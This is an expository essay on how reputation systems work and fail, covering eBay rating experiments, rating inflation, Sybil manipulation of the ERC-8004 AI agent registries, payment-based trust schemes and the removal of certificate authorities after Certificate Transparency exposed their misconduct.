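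Sellers also compete with each other. Discriminators in the donation game help everyone with a good reputation, but a buyer needs only one seller, so an honest seller can lose the sale to one with a better record. Roberts and colleagues expect such competition to make individuals help more and more. They also doubt that indirect reciprocity explains much cooperation in large, fluid societies, where strangers rarely know each other's reputations. Online marketplaces partly address this problem by publishing everyone's record.

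### The price of a good name on eBay

According to Roberts and colleagues, showing that partner choice is at work requires evidence that people with better reputations are chosen more often and end up with higher net payoffs. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues tested part of this with a randomised experiment in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006). Earlier studies had compared different sellers, which made the effect of reputation hard to isolate because experienced sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or stock better goods.

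One of the researchers was an established dealer in vintage postcards. His eBay score, which is the number of users who rated him positively minus the number who rated him negatively, was above 2,000. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and prepared pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, through his established account and the other through a new one. He gave buyers the same service from every account.

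In the 198 usable pairs, 63% of lots sold under the established name and 56% under the new names. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to almost 19%.

Some of the premium may also have come from repeat customers. Buyers who had rated the dealer before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidder-and-lot combinations under his own name and 11% under the new names. They may have bid more because of their own good experience with him rather than his public score, which would be closer to direct reciprocity.

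The premium seems small compared with what a seller could gain by cheating. A seller who takes $15 for a lot and never sends it keeps goods worth perhaps $15, as much as the premium on about twelve honest sales. The temptation to cheat depends on how many sales the seller expects to make and how much one fraud would damage the seller's score. Resnick and colleagues had no estimate of either, so they could not tell whether the premium was large enough to keep sellers honest.

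### One bad rating

In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each. They then sold 35 more pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair sold by an account with complaints and the other by an account without. Accounts with complaints sold 40% of their lots and clean accounts 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. Prices didn't favour the clean accounts either.

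Buyers had good reason to care about past complaints. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one previous neutral or negative rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the total score next to the listing, which hardly differed between the seller accounts. The complaints were also vague and came from accounts with no ratings of their own, so buyers who read them may not have believed them.

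Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. When a seller received its first negative rating, its sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week. Over ten weeks, those rates would compound to a 63% rise and a 57% fall. Later negative ratings arrived 25% more quickly than the first and hurt sales less.

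The two studies' results may differ because real complaints usually follow real problems. A seller who has become careless may lose customers for other reasons too, and in Cabral and Hortacsu's model a seller makes less effort after its first bad rating. The way ratings were displayed also mattered. Resnick and colleagues cite Cabral and Hortacsu's finding that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to show it in 2003. A registry of AI agents could record misconduct accurately and still have little effect if customers had to search for the record.

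Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, as selection against dishonest sellers would require. But sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have left because they lost customers. Others may have decided to leave first and then neglected their customers, or cheated them while their reputations still attracted buyers. Some owners may also have returned under a new name.

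### How retaliation silenced buyers

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007 and found that about 70% of traders left ratings, even though a buyer gains nothing from rating a seller after the sale. They did so partly because buyers and sellers rated each other and could see the other's rating as soon as it appeared. Both sides left ratings in 64% of transactions, compared with about 49% if they had acted independently.

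Buyers and sellers could rate each other, and sellers used their ratings to reward praise and punish complaints. When both sides left unfavourable ratings, the seller's came second more than 85% of the time. The median seller who retaliated against a complaint did so within a day, but took three days to respond to praise. The threat of retaliation could discourage future complaints, and a seller who had retaliated could offer to have both ratings withdrawn.

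Buyers on the American site gave unfavourable ratings in only 1.4% of cases. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate, based partly on how often traders left no rating, that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21% of transactions. Direct reciprocity between the two traders thus distorted the information that other buyers needed. But it also helped get successful sales recorded, because buyers and sellers often exchanged praise.

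To remove the opportunity for retaliation, a marketplace can hide both ratings until each side has submitted one or the deadline has passed. It can also let only buyers give ratings. Bolton and colleagues looked at markets that already used one of these systems:

| Marketplace | Rating system | Buyers who left ratings | Unfavourable ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay, United States | both sides, visible at once | 75% | 1.4% |
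| eBay, Germany | both sides, visible at once | 77% | 1.9% |
| MercadoLivre, Brazil | both sides, hidden for 21 days | 71% | 18.7% |
| Amazon, Germany | only buyers' ratings published | about 41% | 4.1% (three stars or fewer) |

The Brazilian figures may reflect more frequent problems with deliveries and payments in Brazil rather than the success of hidden ratings. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, allows a better comparison because it switched to hidden ratings in 2005. After the switch, the correlation between the two sides' ratings of each other fell from 0.62 to 0.21. However, average ratings did not change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings.

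In spring 2007 eBay kept its old ratings and added detailed ones that only buyers could give and sellers could not trace to a particular buyer. Buyers and sellers could still exchange praise, but a dissatisfied buyer could now praise a seller in one rating and criticise the same seller in the other. Bolton and colleagues ran laboratory markets and concluded that changing how feedback reaches traders can make reputations more accurate and trade more efficient.

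### Why nearly everyone gets five stars

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online labour market where employers hired people for remote work such as programming and data entry. Scores there became less informative even though neither side could see the other's rating before submitting its own. The share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years, so five stars went from marking the best third of jobs to showing only that a job was not among the worst 15%.

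Public ratings might have risen because workers improved, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of what employers thought. For a time, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor other employers could see. Average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave the worker at least four stars in public.

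Employers' written comments also suggest that their standards fell. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early comments to predict their star ratings, and used it to attribute more than half of the rise in scores to lower standards.

They explain the rise by what a bad rating costs the worker, and therefore the employer who gives it:

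1. An employer who is mildly dissatisfied gives four stars instead of three, to avoid an argument or to spare the worker.
2. As other employers do the same, the average rises, and three stars now looks worse to anyone who might hire the worker.
3. Giving three stars therefore does more harm than before, so even fewer employers are willing to do it.

A change in the platform's rules helped to distinguish two possible reasons for high ratings, fear of an argument and sympathy for the worker. After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of each worker's private ratings, in batches that usually hid which employer had given which rating. Workers still had no easy way to retaliate, but a low rating could now keep them from getting jobs. The ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. Employers apparently did not want to harm workers' prospects,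 even anonymously.

Average ratings rose in all five marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues obtained historical data. The researchers expect less inflation where ratings are less personal, as when customers rate products on Amazon. An AI agent might also have no reason to spare another agent a bad rating, but RepuNet's language-model agents gossiped mostly in positive terms.

Rating inflation can also make it easier for sellers to discard a name. If most established sellers average nearly five stars, a cheat who returns under a new name can match them after a few honest jobs. A total score such as eBay's takes longer to rebuild, but it favours high-volume sellers over better ones with fewer sales. If a marketplace shows both numbers, buyers can see when a seller has only a short record, and a high volume of sales doesn't hide poor ratings.

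### Records made to order

Until around 2000, any eBay member could comment on any other. eBay then limited ratings to completed transactions, so a fake review was still possible but required at least a purchase. In their second experiment, Resnick and colleagues invented buyers who bought from the researchers' own seller accounts and left complaints. A dishonest seller could use the same method to praise itself or attack a competitor.

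Language models can write varied, plausible reviews at almost no cost, so the wording of a review is weaker evidence that a real customer wrote it. Requiring reviewers to have bought something adds a cost that language models don't reduce. But a seller who buys from itself loses only the marketplace's fee, so the requirement gives little protection where fees are low.

A seller could even build up a favourable record without faking anything, by making purchases. Cabral and Hortacsu describe sellers who did this. It worked because eBay's score combined the ratings a trader earned as a buyer with those earned as a seller, although buyers have much less opportunity to cheat. Twenty purchases at $1 each could give a newcomer a score of 20 before its first sale. Separate scores for buying and selling would stop purchases from raising a seller's score, and weighting ratings by the value of the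 deal would make those from small deals count for less.

eBay's Chinese site went further and did not count ratings from buyers who had not proved their identity. This made it harder for one party to rate a seller from many accounts, but it also excluded the opinions of honest buyers who had not completed the check.

### Ratings alongside other protection

Buyers may trust a seller because of its ratings or because they expect to get their money back if something goes wrong. When Resnick and colleagues ran their experiments, eBay buyers usually paid first and rarely used escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the goods. eBay pursued fraud but otherwise imposed no penalties on sellers with bad reputations. Buyers therefore had more reason to rely on ratings than they would in a marketplace that guarantees refunds.

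The 8.1% premium measures how much more buyers would pay one honest dealer under a familiar name, not how many sellers would have cheated without ratings. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the time and skill needed to start selling on eBay may have kept some dishonest people away, and that others could make more money elsewhere. AI agents could weaken both barriers if they made it cheap to set up and run many shops.

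Laboratory markets can separate the effect of ratings from that of refunds, courts and bans, because the experimenter can leave those out. In *Trust among Internet Traders*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) found that sellers' own sense of honesty was not enough to sustain trade without a feedback system. Resnick and colleagues describe a related experiment in which information about past conduct made traders more trusting and more trustworthy, though less so than when the same partners met repeatedly. Ratings can thus improve conduct without any other protection, at least for the small sums at stake in a laboratory.

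Buyers on darknet markets, where anonymous vendors sell mostly illegal goods, can hardly go to court if they are cheated. A vendor can sign its messages with the same cryptographic key on several sites, so that customers recognise it if one site closes. But where the site holds payments in escrow, buyers rely on its operator as well as on the vendor's ratings. The operator can exploit its own reputation in an exit scam, taking every payment it holds, however honest the vendors are.

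## Reputation registries and payment networks for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating AI agents without a marketplace operator. It runs on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly, so no single company can delete an entry. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on the blockchains BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe its three registries, each of which is a program running on the blockchain:

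- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file, usually stored elsewhere, that lists its name and services. The owner can sell this identity, and the ratings go with it, so a cheat could buy a good name.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators whom the owner has authorised.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by somebody who repeats the job and has a stake to lose. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains by 13 May 2026, when their data end.

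### One rating, from payment to score

Suppose an agent buys a market report for one cent using x402, a protocol for automatic payments over the web.

1. The seller's server answers the request with a price.
2. The buyer signs a transfer of USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar, and an intermediary records the payment on the blockchain.
3. The seller sends the report.
4. The buyer sends the Reputation Registry the seller's number, a score of 95 and the tag "quality". It can add a link to a file with more details, such as a payment reference.
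5. The registry checks that the buyer isn't the seller's owner or operator. It stores the score and the tag, and publishes the link without opening it.
6. Another buyer asks for the seller's average and lists the reviewers it wants to include. If three reviewers gave 95, 90 and 40, the average is 75. Without the third reviewer it is 92.5.

The registry does not check step 4 against step 2, so someone who bought nothing can leave the same rating. It also has no official score for the seller, because each customer chooses whose ratings to count. Companies can make that choice for their users. For example, an explorer run by Quicknode (2026) counts only scores from 0 to 100 with tags it recognises.

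### Safeguards dropped before launch

Earlier versions of the standard restricted ratings more. The first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), had sellers authorise the customer to leave a rating when accepting a job, and kept ratings in files outside the blockchain. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, kept the authorisation, moved scores onto the blockchain and limited them to between 0 and 100. The live contracts that Xiong and colleagues examined have neither the authorisation nor the limit.

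Authorisation would have prevented anyone from smearing a seller they had never dealt with. But it would also have let a dishonest seller withhold permission from the customers it planned to cheat, unless they insisted on getting that permission before they paid. And it wouldn't have stopped false praise, since a seller could authorise its own fake customers. The later draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks would remain possible.

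### What the registries contained by May 2026

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
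| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service. The number with a working service may be lower, because the classification did not cover whether the services worked. Most of the other agents look like placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. The same description, of a trading agent "with on-chain reputation", was used for 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC.

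Many ratings can't reflect a customer's experience. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so customers couldn't find a service from them through the registry. Across the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings included no reference to a payment or a task.

Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent any payment of the type that x402 uses. Some of the other 93.8% may have been real customers, because a buyer can pay from one wallet and leave ratings from another.

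### How to move an average

The live registry accepts any score between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸ and calculates a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single score of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would block this attack, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average more slowly by adding perfect scores. Raising the average of n ratings from m to t would take n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect scores. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 with four perfect scores, which would cost about one cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needed one perfect score to reach 90, and that 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

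Even honest ratings don't always form a meaningful average, because reviewers use the score field for different things. On Base, 764 scores were above 100, and 730 of these recorded revenue. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the tag "review" appear to have scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100.

To judge whether an attack using fake ratings would be profitable, Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a rating with agents' income. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. But past income doesn't measure the profit from a fake rating, and the study doesn't show that buyers choose agents by their scores. The sums are also so small that thieves have little reason to attack yet.

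### Are the flagged reviewers fakes?

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing who first put money into their wallets. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. They did not count smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, because one contract may serve many unrelated users.

Cryptocurrency exchanges create the same problem. An exchange can pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, which would make them look like one group. Xiong and colleagues do not describe a step that removes exchange wallets. Companies that give their users a little starting money could also cause false matches.

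The behaviour of some groups is hard to explain this way. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, the researchers traced 80 wallets funded through a smart contract to a single operator. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction. But these are selected cases, and the study has no independent check of how many flagged reviewers were under common control.

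Ratings that cite a payment add to the doubt. On Base, 770 ratings cited one, and 713 of these came from flagged reviewers. At least 669 of the 770 cited a real payment, so at least 612 of the flagged reviewers' ratings did. Those reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied references to other people's payments, but they may also have been honest customers with a common funder.

Ratings under common control aren't necessarily false, since a monitoring company might use many wallets to publish accurate reports. On Ethereum, flagged ratings mostly helped the agents they rated. Where an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC, and hardly changed it on Base. Simple self-promotion doesn't explain the results on BSC and Base.

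Even twenty honest reports from one company give a customer only one company's opinion. The safest conclusion from the flags is that these registries contain far fewer independent opinions than ratings, even if the exact percentages are wrong.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

- apply a standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it
- give every tag a fixed unit and range
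- replace the average with a median or trimmed mean and limit each reviewer's weight, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times
- require every rating to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify
- make influence more expensive as more money depends on the score, for instance through stakes
- limit the combined weight of reviewers who share a funder or a verified identity

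They haven't tested these changes, and some would do little on their own. A median resists manipulation only while fewer than half of the ratings are fake, and rated agents averaged just two to seven ratings, so a few fake ones could be enough to change it. A seller can meet a payment requirement by buying from itself, as sellers do in other online marketplaces. Allowing one vote per funding source would make all customers of an exchange share a vote, while an attacker could get more votes by funding each wallet from a different source. Allowing one vote per verified principal would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to check identities.

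Ratings also don't carry over between blockchains. Among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the two scores were essentially uncorrelated (correlation 0.05). *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes giving each agent one identity and one combined score across all blockchains. This would make it harder for agents to leave a bad record behind, but Xiong and colleagues warn that combining scores would spread manipulation from the weakest blockchain to the others.

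Developers have proposed stronger penalties in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*. In one system, AgentBond, agents deposit USDC before they accept work, and two out of three reviewers can award the deposit to a dissatisfied client. A seller can fake its score by hiring itself and recording a real transaction, although AgentBond's developers say faking is impossible because scores come from recorded transactions. AgentBond was running only on a test network, where no real money was at stake.

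### Ratings inferred from payments

Buyers reveal something about sellers by paying them, even if they never leave a rating. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information could replace reviews. They worked at Circle, which issues USDC, and collected 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

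Anduin rates a new provider by looking for links to it from providers that the buyer already uses. Suppose buyer A has paid provider P $4. Two other customers of P have also paid a new provider, N:

| | Paid to P | Paid to N |
|---|---|---|
| Customer C | $8 | $8 |
| Customer D | $1 | $1 |

Anduin has three ways of scoring N, all based on the flow of trust described earlier. The strict version gives N a score of 4, because all the trust has to pass through A's $4 link to P. The second version treats each customer separately, so C can carry 4 and D can carry 1, for a total of 5. The third multiplies the value of A's link by the number of customers who connect P to N, which is two here, for a score of 8.

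An attacker who owns N can create fake customers, and their payments to N cost only fees because the money stays with the attacker. But the fake customers also have to pay P, which keeps that money. Ramji and colleagues proved that under all three versions, a fake provider's score can't exceed what the attacker spends at honest providers, however many fake customers the attacker creates.

They then tested the rules on 813 buyers who started using a new provider in the 30 days after 21 June. The last two columns show what an attacker would have to spend to place a fake provider first, or in the top 25, for all 813 buyers:

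| Providers ranked by | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate flows | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, multiplied flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

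The multiplied version predicted choices about as well as counting shared customers did, and it made first place 23 times as expensive to reach. The $8,259 equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. Large buyers were much cheaper to target relative to their spending. The biggest had spent $12,612, and an attacker could have reached first place in its ranking for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. The attack would be profitable if the attacker could then take more than $291 from this buyer.

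These costs come from simulated attacks on real payment records. They depend on the assumptions that the attacker controls no provider the buyer already uses and that no honest customer has paid the fake provider. A provider that works honestly for months before it starts cheating violates the second assumption, and its past customers' payments would still count as recommendations.

Anduin also can't distinguish satisfied customers from cheated ones, because both have paid. Repeat purchases are better evidence of satisfaction, but 51% of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. When Ramji and colleagues used the number of days on which a buyer had paid a provider, rather than the amount paid, the multiplied version ranked the right provider first 25.5% of the time.

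The method doesn't work for new buyers, who have no providers to start from. New buyers may be common in this market, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day record made another payment in the following 30 days. Some of the others may have come back with a new wallet, but Anduin would treat them as new buyers.

### Limiting the loss

AgentValve, the protocol that uses up trust when a seller cheats, helps a buyer choose a provider and also limits what the buyer can lose, whereas a ranking only helps with the choice. Each payment reserves the trust it relies on, so simultaneous payments can't use the same trust. If honest agents' links to a group of cheats add up to $20, those cheats can put at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at any one time.

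Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype of AgentValve on a network built from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026. Losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 fake identities. But approving an ordinary payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, while the median payment in Anduin's data was one cent. At those prices AgentValve makes sense only for larger purchases.

Escrow has the same difficulty. A separate Ethereum proposal lets a client lock up the payment until an evaluator confirms that the work is done, and the evaluator's reasons can be used in a rating. According to Ramji and colleagues, evaluators' fees and minimum charges (about $1, for example) are far too high for one-cent purchases. The client can act as its own evaluator, but then the seller has to trust the client not to reject good work.

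When a curated registry vets providers in advance, one check can serve many purchases. Ramji and colleagues describe x402 Bazaar as such a registry and suggest that new buyers could start from lists like it. They add that buyers then depend on one authority's judgement, and that human reviewers may not keep up as the number of services grows.

### Effects on conduct

None of these studies shows that a deployed system has made AI agents behave better. Xiong and colleagues examined the ratings and left their effects on customers and sellers to future work. Ramji and colleagues predicted purchases by buyers who had never seen an Anduin score, and AgentValve is a prototype.

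Researchers could repeat the eBay postcard experiment with agents by selling the same service under rated and unrated identities to see whether buyers respond to the ratings. It would be harder to find out whether the ratings make sellers more honest. The blockchain records who was paid, but agents do the work elsewhere, so researchers would have to buy from them and check what they deliver.

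## Certificate authorities and Certificate Transparency

The agent registries are too new to show whether a bad record loses anyone business, but it has done so in the older system of web certificates. The companies that issue these certificates, called certificate authorities, need browsers to accept their certificates, and browser makers have dropped several of them for misconduct.

### What an authority vouches for

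A browser that connects to example.com must verify that it has reached the real site and not an impostor who has intercepted the connection. To make this possible, the site's server presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority. The certificate states that the holder of a particular cryptographic key controls the name example.com. The authority has to check this before signing, but it doesn't vouch for the owner's honesty, so a fraudulent shop can get a valid certificate for its own address.

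Every browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, called a root store, and any authority on the list can sign certificates for almost any site. The owner of example.com can choose a careful authority and still be harmed by a certificate from a careless one. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) points out that a single rogue authority can put everyone at risk. If a list had 100 authorities, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 63%.

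Site owners also used to have no way to learn of such certificates. An attacker could show a false certificate only to chosen victims, and the only other trace of it might be in the authority's own records.

### DigiNotar

In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Prins (2011) presented the security firm Fox-IT's interim findings on 5 September in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, the investigators found traces of the attack from as early as 17 June and 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names. The real number may be higher. According to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*, nobody can establish the total because the intruder deleted log files.

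One of the false certificates covered Google's sites. Browsers often check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server received such requests about this one from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that the requests came from 300,000 IP addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. The number of people may differ, since one person can use several addresses and several people can share one. But the requests suggest that somebody was intercepting Iranian users' connections on a large scale, which would have allowed the attacker to read private email.

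Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates. The Dutch government took over the management of its systems on 3 September, and the company went bankrupt the same month. This severe penalty came after the false certificate had been in use for 25 days. The breach happened even though, as ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* notes, an independent auditor checked DigiNotar every year against the European standard for certificate authorities.

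### How the public logs work

The breach led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can see which certificates authorities have issued. It doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but it makes the certificate hard to hide:

1. The authority signs a preliminary version, called a precertificate, and sends it to several logs run by different organisations. Stradling and Markham (2015) quote the original standard, RFC 6962, under which a false precertificate counts as a false certificate.
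2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set time.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the site.
4. The browser checks the timestamps. According to Cloudflare, many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs.
5. Monitors copy the logs and search them. An owner who finds a certificate for its own site that it never requested can raise the alarm.

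The browser doesn't wait to see whether the operators keep their promise. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the revised standard RFC 9162, explains that anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand proof that the log contains the certificate. If the operator can't supply that proof, that is evidence against them.

### A proof with eight certificates

The proofs depend on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same one. A log arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row combines the two below it. For eight certificates, the tree looks like this:

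| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h1–8 |
| Fours | h1–4, h5–8 |
| Pairs | h1–2, h3–4, h5–6, h7–8 |
| Single certificates | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

The operator signs the root. To prove that the log contains certificate 3, it supplies just three hashes: h4, h1–2 and h5–8. The person checking then works upwards:

1. Hash certificate 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h3–4.
3. Combine h1–2 with h3–4 to get h1–4.
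4. Combine h1–4 with h5–8, and compare the result with the signed root.

Three hashes that lead from certificate 3 to the signed root are called a proof of inclusion, because the operator couldn't find them if the certificate weren't in the tree. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million certificates needs about 20 hashes and a log of a billion needs about 30.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the signed root when the log had six certificates. That root combined h1–4 with h5–6. The log now has eight certificates, and the operator supplies h1–4, h5–6 and h7–8. The monitor combines the first two and must get the old root. It then combines h5–6 with h7–8, combines h1–4 with the result, and must get the new root. If the operator had altered or deleted certificate 3 in the meantime, h1–4 would have changed,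 and no single value could produce both roots.

Neither proof shows whether a certificate is truthful, since the tree would hold a false certificate for Google's sites as securely as a real one.

### Symantec

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the authority Symantec, issued an extended validation (EV) precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google discovered it through Certificate Transparency logs. Chrome had required logging since January for EV certificates, for which the authority also checks the identity of the organisation behind the site. The precertificate came from an internal test and was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think users were at risk.

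Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, writes that Google found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes using only the logs. After another audit, Symantec reported a further 164 certificates, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

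Exposure alone didn't solve the problem. In *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates*, posted on 19 January 2017, Ayer, an independent researcher, listed four certificates for example.com that Symantec had issued six weeks after the logging rule took effect. The domain's owner confirmed that it had not authorised them. Symantec later said that Ayer had found the certificates by analysing public logs. They came from a partner company that could issue certificates in Symantec's name, and independent auditors had examined this partner too.

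In March, Google said that its inquiry had started with 127 certificates and had grown to include at least 30,000, issued over several years. It also said that Symantec had let at least four outside parties issue certificates without supervising them properly. CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017) reports that Symantec strongly objected and disputed the figure of 30,000.

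Google withdrew trust from Symantec's certificates in stages, because they had made up more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) scheduled Chrome to stop trusting older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's report. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* gives a similar timetable for Firefox. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it.

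### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

In later removals the logs mattered less as a source of evidence. In March 2024 an outsider told the authority Entrust that some of its EV certificates lacked a required link to its policies (van Brouwershaven, 2024, *EV TLS Certificate cPSuri missing*). The omission didn't help anyone impersonate a site, but Entrust found it in about 26,668 certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke them, but by 1 May it had revoked 55%.

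Wilson (2024), writing for Mozilla, gave Entrust until 7 June to present a credible plan for regaining trust. Google announced on 27 June that Chrome would drop the company. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) bases the decision on six years of compliance failures, broken commitments and a lack of measurable progress in response to public incident reports, rather than on certificates found in the logs. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same reasons for dropping Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

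Certificate authorities can survive mistakes if they report them and fix the cause. This resembles the leading eight social norms, under which an offender also has to make amends. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* calls failure to keep commitments perhaps the most egregious signal.

Browsers use the logs to decide which certificates to reject. Chrome rejects certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock if their earliest log timestamp is later than 31 July 2025. Log operators issue these timestamps, so an authority can't change them by backdating its certificates. DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates* gives the cut-off dates for Entrust as 11 November 2024 at Google, 15 November at Apple and 30 November at Mozilla. Certificates logged before the cut-off keep working until they expire, which gives sites time to switch to another authority.

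Entrust stayed in the certificate business after its removal from the root stores. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) replied on Entrust's behalf that the company was disappointed but committed to improvement. Cloudflare reports that Entrust then arranged to keep providing trusted certificates through a partnership with another authority, SSL.com.

### Why customers didn't do the selecting

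In each of these cases, browser makers removed the authority. Its customers, the site owners, had little reason to leave it, because switching to a stricter authority takes time and perhaps money, and the site remains exposed to false certificates from the old one as long as browsers accept them. Some owners opposed the removals. In the discussion of Google's March 2017 proposal, one complained that dropping an earlier authority, StartCom, had hurt many innocent sites and deprived them of a much cheaper supplier.

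Rejecting a certificate also harms the browser maker. The user sees an error page, and Google noted that people often blame the browser if no other browser rejects the certificate. Discriminators have the same problem under image scoring. Browser makers can reduce the damage by acting together, and they agreed on a common plan for Symantec.

This is closer to breeding than to an open market, since a few companies decide which authorities stay. They have this power because an authority that major browsers reject has almost nothing left to sell. But their power is weaker against large authorities. DigiNotar lost its business within weeks, while Symantec had almost two years and still had a business to sell. The cases differed in more than size, because attackers had used DigiNotar's certificates and nobody had shown comparable harm from Symantec's. Still, Google gave Symantec's market share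 as a reason for going slowly.

### Logged but unnoticed

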